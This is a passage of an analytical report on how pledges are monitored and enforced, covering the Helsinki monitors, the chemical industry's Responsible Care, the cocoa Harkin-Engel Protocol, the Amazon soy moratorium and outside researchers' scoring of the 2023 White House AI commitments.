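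China's communist leaders never accepted the Helsinki principles and are still in power. The historian Vladislav Zubok, introducing the H-Diplo roundtable, calls this a challenge to explanations based on norms. It could equally be read in Thomas's favour, since the regime that refused the norms survived. Albania counts against that reading, because its communists also stayed out and still lost power, though later than their neighbours. Both comparisons are weak evidence, since China and Albania differed from the Soviet Union in many other ways. The Albanian leaders' motives are better evidence. Mëhill Kaba, working from newly declassified Albanian archives, found that they stayed out partly because they recognised that stability at home required isolation, so at least one communist government did not think the promises were harmless.

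### Economic decline, military pressure and Gorbachev

*New Histories of the End of the Cold War* sorts the standard English-language explanations of why the Cold War ended into five groups. One group emphasises American initiative, but its members disagree about President Reagan: some admire his toughness and others his flexibility.

Gottfried Niedhart, a historian of détente, emphasizes the economic explanation in the H-Diplo roundtable. He asks whether Gorbachev was ever really converted to Western ideas or was responding to an inefficient economy and a costly empire. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had money and knew that the Soviet Union was weak, and in Niedhart's view Kohl's negotiations with Gorbachev ended up "as a matter of cash". Niedhart also doubts that the Final Act much influenced the thinking of Erich Honecker in East Germany or Nicolae Ceauşescu in Romania.

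Others credit military competition. Peter Schweizer argued in *Victory* that Reagan's pressure directly caused the Soviet collapse, while Raymond Garthoff argued in *The Great Transition* that Western pressure prolonged both the Cold War and the Soviet regime. A scholar who had worked through declassified American records found the simple version of Schweizer's argument hard to sustain at a roundtable of the Gorbachev Foundation (2014). American military budgets fell in real terms from fiscal year 1985, just as Gorbachev took office, and Soviet military spending kept rising until 1990. The Truman administration had tried harder to roll back Soviet power when the Soviet state was weaker, and had failed. Schweizer also claimed that Washington got Saudi Arabia to flood the oil market, but Saudi output fell from 9.9 million barrels a day at the end of 1980 to about 3.4 million in 1985.

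The same speaker thought two narrower policies did matter. NATO stationed new intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and the United States armed the guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. In the speaker's view, both policies discredited hardliners in Moscow and so gave Gorbachev more room to try a different approach.

Gorbachev always denied that the West had forced his reforms. He had an obvious interest in denying it, since his conservative opponents accused him of treason, but many historians also explain the reforms mainly by his own aims. Zubok calls his leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history" and shares some of Niedhart's doubts about the Final Act. The historian Oliver Bange, in the collection that Pap reviews, argues that Soviet leaders under Gorbachev traded concessions on human rights for military security, a trade the Stasi regarded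 as a sell-out.

Thomas and Snyder concede part of this. Thomas says the norms contributed to the outcome alongside other factors, and adds that realist theory, which explains states' actions by their power and interests, failed to predict the changes. This is a fair criticism of realism but only weak support for Thomas, since a rival theory's failure does not show how much the norms contributed. Snyder accepts that the new Soviet leaders concluded for themselves that the country could not develop without changing its human-rights policy, as Bloed notes.

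A stronger reply to the economic and military explanations follows from what both authors say about diplomacy. A failing economy can explain why Gorbachev needed Western goodwill, but not why that goodwill came to depend partly on how Moscow treated dissidents. Western governments might have settled for missile cuts and trade. They cared about dissidents in part because activists had spent ten years putting names and cases in front of them. According to the Gorbachev Foundation speaker, by the end of the 1980s Gorbachev's wish to stay on good terms with the West increasingly constrained his treatment of human-rights activists and peaceful nationalist movements. The speaker doubted that this wish ever overrode Gorbachev's other aims, but was sure it made him more cautious.

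### Without the Act, or without the monitors

Morgan writes in the H-Diplo roundtable that Gorbachev "might well have implemented the same policies" if the CSCE had never met. But the Final Act reinforced Gorbachev's convictions and gave him a tool against hardliners. Gorbachev told the Politburo that the third basket obliged the Soviet Union to stop jamming Western radio, and he ordered the army to follow the CSCE's rules on military openness over the objections of the chief of the general staff. Morgan concludes that the agreement affected how quickly and in what way the Soviet order collapsed, but was not the main cause of the collapse.

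Soviet dissidents could cite other texts besides the Helsinki Final Act, including the two UN human-rights covenants, which were legally binding and which the Soviet Union ratified in 1973. But the Final Act brought Soviet diplomats back every few years to a meeting where Western governments could ask about Yuri Orlov, which the covenants did not do. Without it, Western complaints would probably have been more scattered, and Gorbachev would have had one fewer argument to use on his colleagues.

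The process is harder to imagine without the monitors. The US Helsinki Commission might well have existed anyway, since Millicent Fenwick had met Soviet dissenters before the Moscow Group formed, and its staff could still have questioned emigrants. But emigrants could not have investigated a school in Vilnius the month after hearing of a complaint, as monitors inside the country could. Western governments would have known of few cases beyond the famous ones, and Moscow could have satisfied them more easily by releasing a few famous dissidents.

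The monitors also unintentionally affected Western demands. Several went to prison for monitoring, and Western governments and campaigners then asked for their release. Some of Gorbachev's concessions therefore reversed punishments that the monitoring had provoked. Any estimate of what the monitors achieved has to subtract the years they spent in the camps.

Soviet reform after 1985 would probably have happened without the Helsinki monitors, but it is less likely that human rights would have had as clear a place in it.

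### How the commitments weakened after 2000

For about a decade after 1990, the commitments looked secure. In the Charter of Paris of November 1990, the CSCE states, including the Soviet Union, endorsed what had been the Western reading of the Final Act. The CSCE became a permanent organisation, the OSCE, in 1995. It sent missions into countries where its commitments were at risk, and in a few cases governments let them do serious work. Its group in Chechnya had only six international staff, but it helped broker the agreement that ended the first Chechen war in 1996.

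That success caused resentment in parts of the Russian establishment, according to the Centre for European Reform. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and thought the OSCE too concerned with human rights and too interested in the post-communist East. At the first ministerial meeting of his presidency, that November, Russia blocked the final declaration. Over the following years it closed off one source of outside information after another:

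- During the second Chechen war, Russia prevented the Chechnya group from doing its job. The group closed in 2002.
- In 2002 Moscow encouraged Belarus to shut the OSCE's monitoring group in Minsk.
- After invading Georgia in 2008, Russia ensured that the mission there closed as well.
- It allowed a monitoring mission into Ukraine in 2014 but kept it out of Crimea and hindered it in the occupied east. The OSCE had to evacuate the mission after the full-scale invasion of 2022, and the occupation authorities later imprisoned some of its local staff.

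Putin also revived the Soviet legal argument in a 2007 speech in Munich. He called the OSCE a "vulgar instrument" of some countries' foreign policy and rejected the statement Moscow had accepted in 1991, that human rights in any participating state were a legitimate concern of all the others. Russia has since refused to let the OSCE observe its elections or to deal with the rapporteurs other states appointed to investigate abuses in occupied Ukraine.

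In January 2023 a Moscow court dissolved the Moscow Helsinki Group, which activists had revived in 1989. The Justice Ministry had complained that the group was registered in Moscow but worked in other regions. The original group had also worked outside Moscow, as when Lyudmila Alexeyeva travelled to Vilnius in 1976. No OSCE body had the power to reverse the judgment. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding rulings, but it had no jurisdiction over the case because Russia had ceased to be a party to its convention four months earlier.

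The OSCE's rules left the other states with few options. It has 57 participating states and, with few exceptions, can decide only by consensus. Russia therefore still cannot delete Principle VII on its own, but it can obstruct the new decisions the OSCE constantly needs to keep running. It has held the OSCE's budget down by threatening to veto increases. At the ministerial meeting in Malta in December 2024, states agreed on four senior appointments and the date and place of the next meeting, but on nothing else of substance. States can still appoint rapporteurs without Russia's consent, but they cannot make Russia let them in.

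Russia's complaint of double standards has some basis, as the Centre for European Reform concedes, though it mainly blames Russia. NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 hardly respected the Helsinki principles, even if it was morally justified. Britain and Ireland worked with other EU members to keep the OSCE out of Northern Ireland, where its expertise might have been useful. Britain and the United States insisted on thorough election observation in the former Soviet Union, but their own laws made it difficult or impossible for observers to get similar access to their elections. In 2001 the EU supported closing the OSCE missions in Estonia and Latvia, both candidates for EU membership, while Russia was complaining about the treatment of Russian speakers there. That complaint may have been specious, but closing the missions made it harder to refute.

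All of this made Russia's refusals easier to defend, though it doesn't excuse closing a mission in a war zone. The Helsinki process had rested on the idea that every signatory was open to the same questions, and some Americans had applied that idea at home. The historian Carl Bon Tempo, in a chapter that Pap discusses, shows how the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, used the US government's human-rights commitments abroad to demand attention to racial discrimination in the United States.

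Additions in 1989 and 1991 made the promises Putin inherited stronger on paper than those Brezhnev signed. They still influenced Putin less than the vaguer 1975 text had influenced Gorbachev, who wanted Western money and trust and could lose both. By 2022 Russia had accepted sweeping Western sanctions as a consequence of its war, and a rapporteur's critical report added little further pressure. The monitors of 1976 had documented breaches for years before a Soviet leader had much reason to care, and their work was still useful when one did, but it could not guarantee that his successors would care too.

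## Three industry pledges: chemicals, cocoa and soy

Companies can face outside pressure sooner than the Soviet government did, because customers can leave them and legislators can regulate them. Chemical manufacturers, chocolate makers and soy traders each made a public promise when they feared one of these outcomes. The chemical companies began with no outside checks or working penalties. The chocolate companies had careful outside monitors, but faced little more than criticism when they missed a deadline. The soy traders used satellite images to find farms that broke their rule, then refused to buy from them.

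### Chemicals: a code that nobody outside checked

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged every chemical company's reputation, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which became the standard test of the industry's response.

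The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded by creating Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes described what a company should set up but let it decide what to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

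Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's stated policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the study. A board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish one another.

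Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Many economists expected polluting companies to join to look responsible and then skip the expensive parts. Others thought informal pressure might be enough, because chief executives would not want to look bad in front of their peers and companies that met regularly would pick up one another's norms and methods.

King and Lenox could test these predictions because American law requires larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the thresholds at which companies must report an accidental spill, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

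They also had to allow for the fact that big plants pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each sector and year they estimated the emissions they would expect from a plant of a given size:

expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant's score was the standardised gap between its actual and expected emissions. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. The researchers tested whether members' scores improved faster than non-members' after 1990.

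The members improved more slowly, by an estimated 0.045 points a year in the comparison of companies and 0.021 in the comparison of plants. Both gaps were statistically significant, but neither was large. The company gap was about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. King and Lenox also ran a stricter version that compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies that join and those that don't. The gap was then no longer significant, but that estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about saying that Responsible Care made members worse, though they were more confident that it had not made them better.

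Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. But in the company-level estimates, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about two. Dirtier companies were also more likely to be members. This fits King and Lenox's worry that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", making good and bad performers look alike to outsiders. They also mention that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

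Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They used data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft of the paper illustrates their approach with a company that owns two plants. If local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. Joining also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey therefore gives Dow a reason to join that has nothing to do with conditions in Louisiana. Such differences let the researchers separate the effect of membership from the character of the companies that choose it. For the full sample, which included companies with a single plant, they relied on other predictors of membership,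 such as whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of ordinary progress. The method assumes that engineers did not carry cleaner techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana. If they did, membership would probably look better than it was, so this weakness does not clearly count in the programme's favour. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, members did no better than non-members on average. They did 7–9% worse on one measure of air pollution, but only in some versions of the model.

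Responsible Care appears to have done better on accidents than on emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, though even that was worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses. One plausible reason for the difference between accidents and emissions is that an explosion is expensive for the company that suffers it, whereas routine legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company that learned from its peers how to prevent accidents therefore had its own reasons to use the advice.

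### What outside certification added

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings and then acted on them. In October 2002, industry representatives told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 members had to obtain certificates from independent auditors. King also described a new system for disciplining companies that failed to comply, and thought the early signs were good.

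Later studies of certification were less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small improvement, but probably not a large one.

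The auditors' instructions help to explain these results. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic and colleagues, companies had to show that they had a management system, with goals and a way to review them, and that they were making progress. Nobody set an emissions level that a plant had to reach, so an auditor could honestly certify a company whose pollution was no lower than its neighbour's. Another possible explanation in the draft is that non-members had to do much of the same work by 2002, when laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988.

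King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with one in nuclear power, which American utilities run through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees had judged the nuclear programme highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was also an industry body, but a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed it. The institute twice gave the Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry was also smaller and less competitive, so the regulator may not fully explain the programme's success. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no reason to protect it.

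### Cocoa: four missed targets in public view

The chocolate industry soon faced informed outsiders of this kind. In June 2001 the Knight-Ridder newspapers reported that children were working as slaves on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, which exported more than 40% of the world's cocoa. Representative Eliot Engel of New York responded with an amendment that would give the Food and Drug Administration $250,000 to develop a label for chocolate made without child slave labour. The House passed it by a wide margin. Senators Tom Harkin and Herbert Kohl told the companies they would propose a Senate version if necessary.

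The industry negotiated instead. Harkin (2002), *Ending the Worst Forms of Child Labor and Forced Labor*, is a statement to the Senate that describes what the companies had to do to avoid legislation and enters the resulting agreement in the record. Two trade associations signed this agreement, the Harkin-Engel Protocol, on 19 September 2001, and the heads of eight companies, including Nestlé's American chocolate business, Hershey and M&M/Mars, personally supported it. The protocol listed six steps with dates. The last and hardest was to develop and implement, by 1 July 2005, industry-wide standards for publicly certifying that cocoa had been grown without any of the "worst forms of child labor", a term from an International Labour Organization convention that covers slavery, trafficking and work likely to harm a child's health or safety.

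The Senate version of the bill never appeared, in part because of these negotiations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production*. The industry completed the first five steps but missed the deadline for the sixth, and a series of new targets followed.

| Year of promise | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Public certification across the industry | July 2005 |
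| 2005 | Certification covering half the cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana | July 2008 |
| 2008 | Independently verified certification across both countries' cocoa sectors | End of 2010 |
| 2010 | A 70% reduction in the worst forms of child labour | 2020 |
| 2020 | Programmes against child labour that reach all cocoa farmers | 2025 |

The industry missed or postponed the first four deadlines. Harkin and Engel announced the first extension together with the industry in the 2005 *Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel*. Both said they were disappointed, but Engel added that he was "comfortable that the industry is committed to moving forward". The industry offered more than $5 million a year for certification and for programmes to help the region's cocoa farmers, a little over $3 for each of the more than 1.5 million farming families.

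The kind of promise changed as well as the date. The first three targets concerned a certification system, which the companies could build. The 2010 target concerned the number of children in harmful work, which was closer to what the public cared about but depended on much that the companies did not control. The 2020 target returned to the companies' own activity, and a programme can reach every farmer without removing any children from dangerous work. Someone who looked only at the current target could easily miss that it measured something different from the last one.

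Even the meaning of certification was in dispute. In 2008 the industry was using the word to mean surveying conditions and reporting on them. The International Labor Rights Forum (2008), a campaign group, complained to Harkin that this certified neither a process nor a product, and gave shoppers no assurance about the companies whose chocolate they bought.

#### The university monitors

The industry's first monitor was the Cocoa Verification Working Group, which the industry funded. Even this group published a report that Harkin called discouraging. In the 2005 statement, Harkin announced that an independent body would take over.

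The US Department of Labor contracted Tulane University in New Orleans to do the job, and work began in September 2006. Over the next three years, Tulane's researchers ran a pilot study and two nationally representative surveys of child labour in cocoa in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, according to the International Cocoa Initiative's *Oversight of public and private initiatives*. They also studied the trafficking of children from Burkina Faso and Mali, and assessed projects meant to help children in cocoa areas. The companies did not pay for this work and could not stop its publication.

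In September 2010, the Tulane researchers reported that the industry had not come close to its certification targets, according to a Jerusalem Post article from the time. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oversight of public and private initiatives* quotes a passage in which they called the Protocol "a catalyst for action" but found the industry still far from an independently verified system.

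That same month, the governments of the United States, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana joined the industry in a new agreement with a 2020 deadline. According to the *Declaration of Joint Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol* (2010), the U.S. Labor Department committed $10 million, and the companies, which had missed the earlier targets, committed $7 million over five years and promised to consider $3 million more. The U.S. government had also paid for the monitoring.

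NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, carried out the later survey, which the Labor Department also funded, and published the results in October 2020. It estimated that 1.56 million children were in child labour in cocoa production in the two countries, nearly all of them doing hazardous work such as using sharp tools or carrying heavy loads. Among children in farming households in the cocoa-growing areas, the share in child labour had risen from 31% to 45% over ten years, although the target had been a 70% reduction.

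Richard Scobey, president of the World Cocoa Foundation, an industry body, told the German broadcaster DW that the companies had not lacked commitment and that the target had been too ambitious. He added that NORC itself acknowledged this. That is a reasonable defence for falling short of 70%, but it does not explain why the share rose. A better explanation is that cocoa production in the two countries grew by 62% over the same decade, by NORC's figures, and much of the extra work fell to families who could not afford to hire adults. The foundation announced at the same time that its members would spend about $1.2 billion on paying farmers more than the market price, as Fortune (2020) reported. This was much more than the $5 million a year of 2005, and came nineteen years after the Protocol.

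The surveys cannot show what would have happened without the Protocol, and child labour might have risen even further. A civil war that began in 2002 and another conflict in 2010–11 would also have disrupted any programme in Côte d'Ivoire. These conflicts made the task harder, but they do not explain why nobody penalised the companies when they failed, including in 2005, when they missed a step that Harkin said company representatives had themselves thought possible in three to five years.

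Part of the reason is that the monitors, Tulane and NORC, estimated how common child labour was across whole regions. This was the right way to find out whether the problem was shrinking, but shoppers and customs officers could not use the estimates to tell whether Hershey's cocoa was worse than Nestlé's. The companies shared the blame for the total, so none could escape it by doing better than the others. The politicians who received the reports could still have punished the whole industry by reviving the label bill, but they chose to keep working with the companies, and each new deadline made the previous one look less final.

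### Soy: satellites and a refusal to buy

The soy traders' promise began with a similar scandal. In April 2006 Greenpeace traced soy from newly cleared land in the Brazilian Amazon to chicken sold in Europe, including by McDonald's. McDonald's and other European food companies pressed their suppliers because they did not want to be associated with the clearing. That July the traders' two Brazilian associations announced the Amazon Soy Moratorium. Their members, who bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon, would not buy soy from land cleared after 24 July 2006. The promise originally ran for two years, but the traders kept renewing it and made it indefinite in 2016. Before then, they had moved the cut-off date to July 2008 to match Brazil's new forest law, which forgave some of the earlier clearing.

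#### Matching a clearing to a farm

A working group of traders and environmental organisations ran the checks together. The process had several steps:

1. Brazil's space research institute, INPE, publishes a map each year of newly cleared forest in the Amazon, drawn from satellite images.
2. Analysts kept the clearings that lay in the main soy-growing municipalities and dated from after the cut-off.
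3. They looked at those plots in a series of images taken through the growing season. A soy field turns green and then fades on a recognisable schedule, which distinguishes it from pasture or regrowing forest. In the early years, the group also sent aircraft to photograph suspicious plots.
4. They laid the confirmed soy plots over maps of property boundaries to find out which farm each belonged to.
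5. The traders received a list of the offending farms and blocked purchases from them, and auditors checked the traders' purchases against the list.

This worked without farmers having to let anyone onto their farms. They also had few other places to sell, because almost all large buyers used the same list.

#### What happened to the forest

Holly Gibbs and colleagues published the best-known assessment, *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, in Science in 2015. In the two years before the pact, nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon occurred on newly cleared forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1%. The area planted with soy in the Amazon had still increased by 1.3 million hectares, mostly on land that farmers had cleared earlier for cattle.

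The pact may have moved clearing elsewhere instead of stopping it. Because it covered only the field where the soy grew, a farmer could plant soy on old pasture and clear new forest for the displaced cattle, sometimes on the same property. Gibbs and colleagues found at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally since the pact began, while the traders had excluded only 115 farms for breaking the pact.

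The pact did not cover the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon, so soy growers could also move there. Between 2007 and 2013, 11% to 23% of each year's soy expansion in the Cerrado replaced native vegetation. That alone does not show that the pact caused the clearing, because soy was already expanding there before 2006.

The bigger difficulty is that the Brazilian government was cracking down on deforestation at the same time. Clearing in the Amazon fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, before the pact could have had any effect, and by 2012 it was 84% below its 2004 level. A drop in soy prices also made new fields less attractive. In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Nature Food, 2020), Robert Heilmayr and colleagues tried to isolate the pact's contribution by comparing land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, inside and outside the Amazon, before and after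 2006. A general crackdown should have affected both kinds of land, whereas the pact should have mattered mainly where soy could grow. They estimated that the pact prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, give or take 9,000.

That is a wide margin, and any clearing that the pact pushed into the Cerrado would make its effect look larger than it was. But the low end of the estimate is still well above zero. Heilmayr and colleagues also stressed that the pact depended on public property registers and satellite monitoring. The traders penalized violators using a detection system built mostly by the Brazilian state.

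#### How the pact came apart

Many Brazilian farmers resented the traders' rule because it punished them for clearing land legally. Brazil's forest law lets an Amazon landowner clear part of a property, usually up to a fifth, but the rule allowed no clearing. Farm groups argued that companies controlling most of the market had formed a buyers' cartel by agreeing whose crops to refuse.

In 2024 Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy-producing state, passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that joined agreements stricter than Brazilian environmental law. A Supreme Court justice suspended the law that December, but later allowed its central provision to take effect from 1 January 2026. In August 2025 the investigative arm of Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a case against the traders and ordered them to suspend the pact while it investigated. CADE's tribunal postponed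 that order until 1 January 2026.

The traders now faced a loss of tax benefits and a possible cartel judgment if they kept their promise. In January 2026 ABIOVE, which represents the largest of them, announced that it was withdrawing. Individual companies could still apply their own rules, but a farmer refused by one buyer could no longer expect the others to refuse too.

### Why the results differed

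The five questions from the start of this report bring out how differently the pledges worked.

| | Chemicals, before certification | Cocoa | Soy, until 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider recognise a breach? | Rarely, because companies set their own targets | Yes for the dates, but the meaning of "certification" was disputed | Yes: soy on land cleared after a fixed date |
| Could an outsider learn of it? | Emissions were public, but companies assessed their own compliance | Yes for the industry, through public surveys, but not company by company | Yes, farm by farm |
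| Who heard, and could they act? | A trade association that expelled nobody | Politicians who could have legislated and did not | Traders who bought most of the crop |
| What did a breach cost? | Mild pressure from other companies | Criticism, then a new deadline | The farm lost most of its buyers |
| Could the promiser rewrite it? | Yes, through the association | Yes, with the politicians' agreement | Yes, and any trader could leave |

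The cocoa pledge is strong evidence that good monitoring is not enough. Its monitors, Tulane and NORC, were independent and well funded and published their results, but the companies still missed their targets. The chemical pledge suggests that companies may agree to monitoring that doesn't measure results. Auditors visited the plants but examined management systems, and the audits did not detectably reduce pollution or accidents. The soy pledge had a clear rule and a check for exactly what it prohibited, and the people who received the results could impose the penalty within a season.

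The penalty probably made much of the difference, but soy was also an easier problem. A few large companies bought from big mechanised farms, and anyone with the right satellite images could see cleared forest. Cocoa comes from more than a million small family farms, and satellites can't detect children working on them. If chocolate companies had refused to buy from any farm where a child worked, they might have made the poorest families poorer without getting their children into school. The outcomes are also hard to compare. Economists measured the chemical companies against similar companies that had made no pledge, but nobody could do the same for cocoa because almost the whole industry had signed.

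The soy pact also differed from the other two pledges in that the traders made the promise but farmers bore most of the cost of keeping it, by giving up land they could otherwise have planted. A company can enforce a rule against its suppliers much more easily than against itself. The chemical companies had promised to change their own plants, and the chocolate companies to fix a problem at their own expense. AI developers' safety pledges are mostly of this more difficult kind, since they concern the developers' own models.

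European customers pushed the soy traders into the pact in 2006, and it held for almost two decades because keeping it was usually cheaper for the traders than leaving. By 2026, keeping it had become expensive because Mato Grosso could take away their tax benefits on a fixed date, a more definite threat than the customers' displeasure. The pact had a precise rule and excellent satellite data, but no outside enforcer to stop the traders from leaving.

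Competition law had also weakened the chemical pledge from the start, by discouraging the association from writing real penalties into Responsible Care. In Brazil, it was used to challenge penalties that were already working. Any group of rivals that agrees to punish rule-breakers risks the same challenge unless a government authorises the arrangement or does the punishing itself.

INPE still publishes its maps of the Amazon every year, so researchers will be able to see whether soy growers return to newly cleared forest now that traders no longer jointly refuse to buy soy grown there.

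## The 2023 White House commitments, scored by outside researchers

The soy traders could find out which farms had broken their rule. Nobody had comparable information about the AI companies that made promises to the White House in July 2023, and the government did not arrange to collect any.

### Eight promises and no monitor

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the companies agreed to do:

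1. Attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), using both staff and outside experts, and look for risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.
2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and disloyal employees.
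4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society.
8. Use advanced AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House called this second round an "important bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

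The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than every model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Without that change, a company well behind the leaders could have signed promises that applied to none of its models.

The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept them and set no date for a progress report. Only the sixth promise required the companies to publish anything.

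### Turning the promises into 480 judgments

The first systematic check of all the signers came two years later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applied them to 16 companies, making 480 judgments in total.

The third commitment, for example, called for companies to store and handle model weights in a secure environment, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and limit access to people whose jobs required it. Each of these was an indicator worth one point. Anthropic earned the first point by describing its security controls for weights, and the second because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider-risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access without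 specifically saying that they restricted access to the weights. It therefore scored two out of three, or 67%.

The researchers used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and safety policies. In addition to their own reading, they used an AI search tool and checked the documents it found. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, partly so that each company could control its score by deciding what to disclose.

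Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. All four then discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call 76% substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording, so even careful readers often could not tell whether a company had kept a commitment.

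### The scores at the end of 2024

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53% in the revised version of the study and 52% in the conference version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
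|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The study's headline average for protecting model weights is 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. Elsewhere the study gives 23%, because its detailed scores award Palantir full marks while its introduction counts Palantir among the 11. Both figures are lower than the average for any of the other seven commitments. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

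The highest average is also somewhat inflated. Companies that made no audio or image models received all four points for marking AI-generated content because they had nothing to mark. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was still about 84%.

The overall score also depends on how the researchers divided the text of the commitments into points. Public reporting accounted for seven of the 30 points and red-teaming for only three. A company gained as much by describing its model's abilities, which helps sell the model, as by bringing in outside experts to attack it. All 16 companies earned the point for describing abilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for testing the full range of listed dangers. If each of the eight commitments had counted equally, the average score would have fallen to 49%.

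### Why early signers did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suggest the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better, not because it had slightly longer to publish evidence, since both groups had more than 15 months.

The scores divide even more sharply by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the leading developers. Its six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six had signed in the first round. The only other first-round signer, Inflection, scored 37%, below the second-round average. Signing early therefore seems to have mattered less than being one of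 the large or leading developers the White House had written the commitments for.

Forum membership itself could raise a company's score, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence that the company shared information with its rivals and belonged to a forum that discussed risks. But those two indicators can account for at most about seven points of the 34-percentage-point gap between members and non-members. The Forum may have helped in other ways, since it published technical guidance partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. It may also have attracted companies that already had safety teams and published a lot about their work.

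Wang and colleagues had no scores for the AI companies from before the commitments, and no comparison group of companies that had not signed. King and Lenox, in their study of Responsible Care, could compare members with non-members before and after that programme began.

### What the companies said when asked

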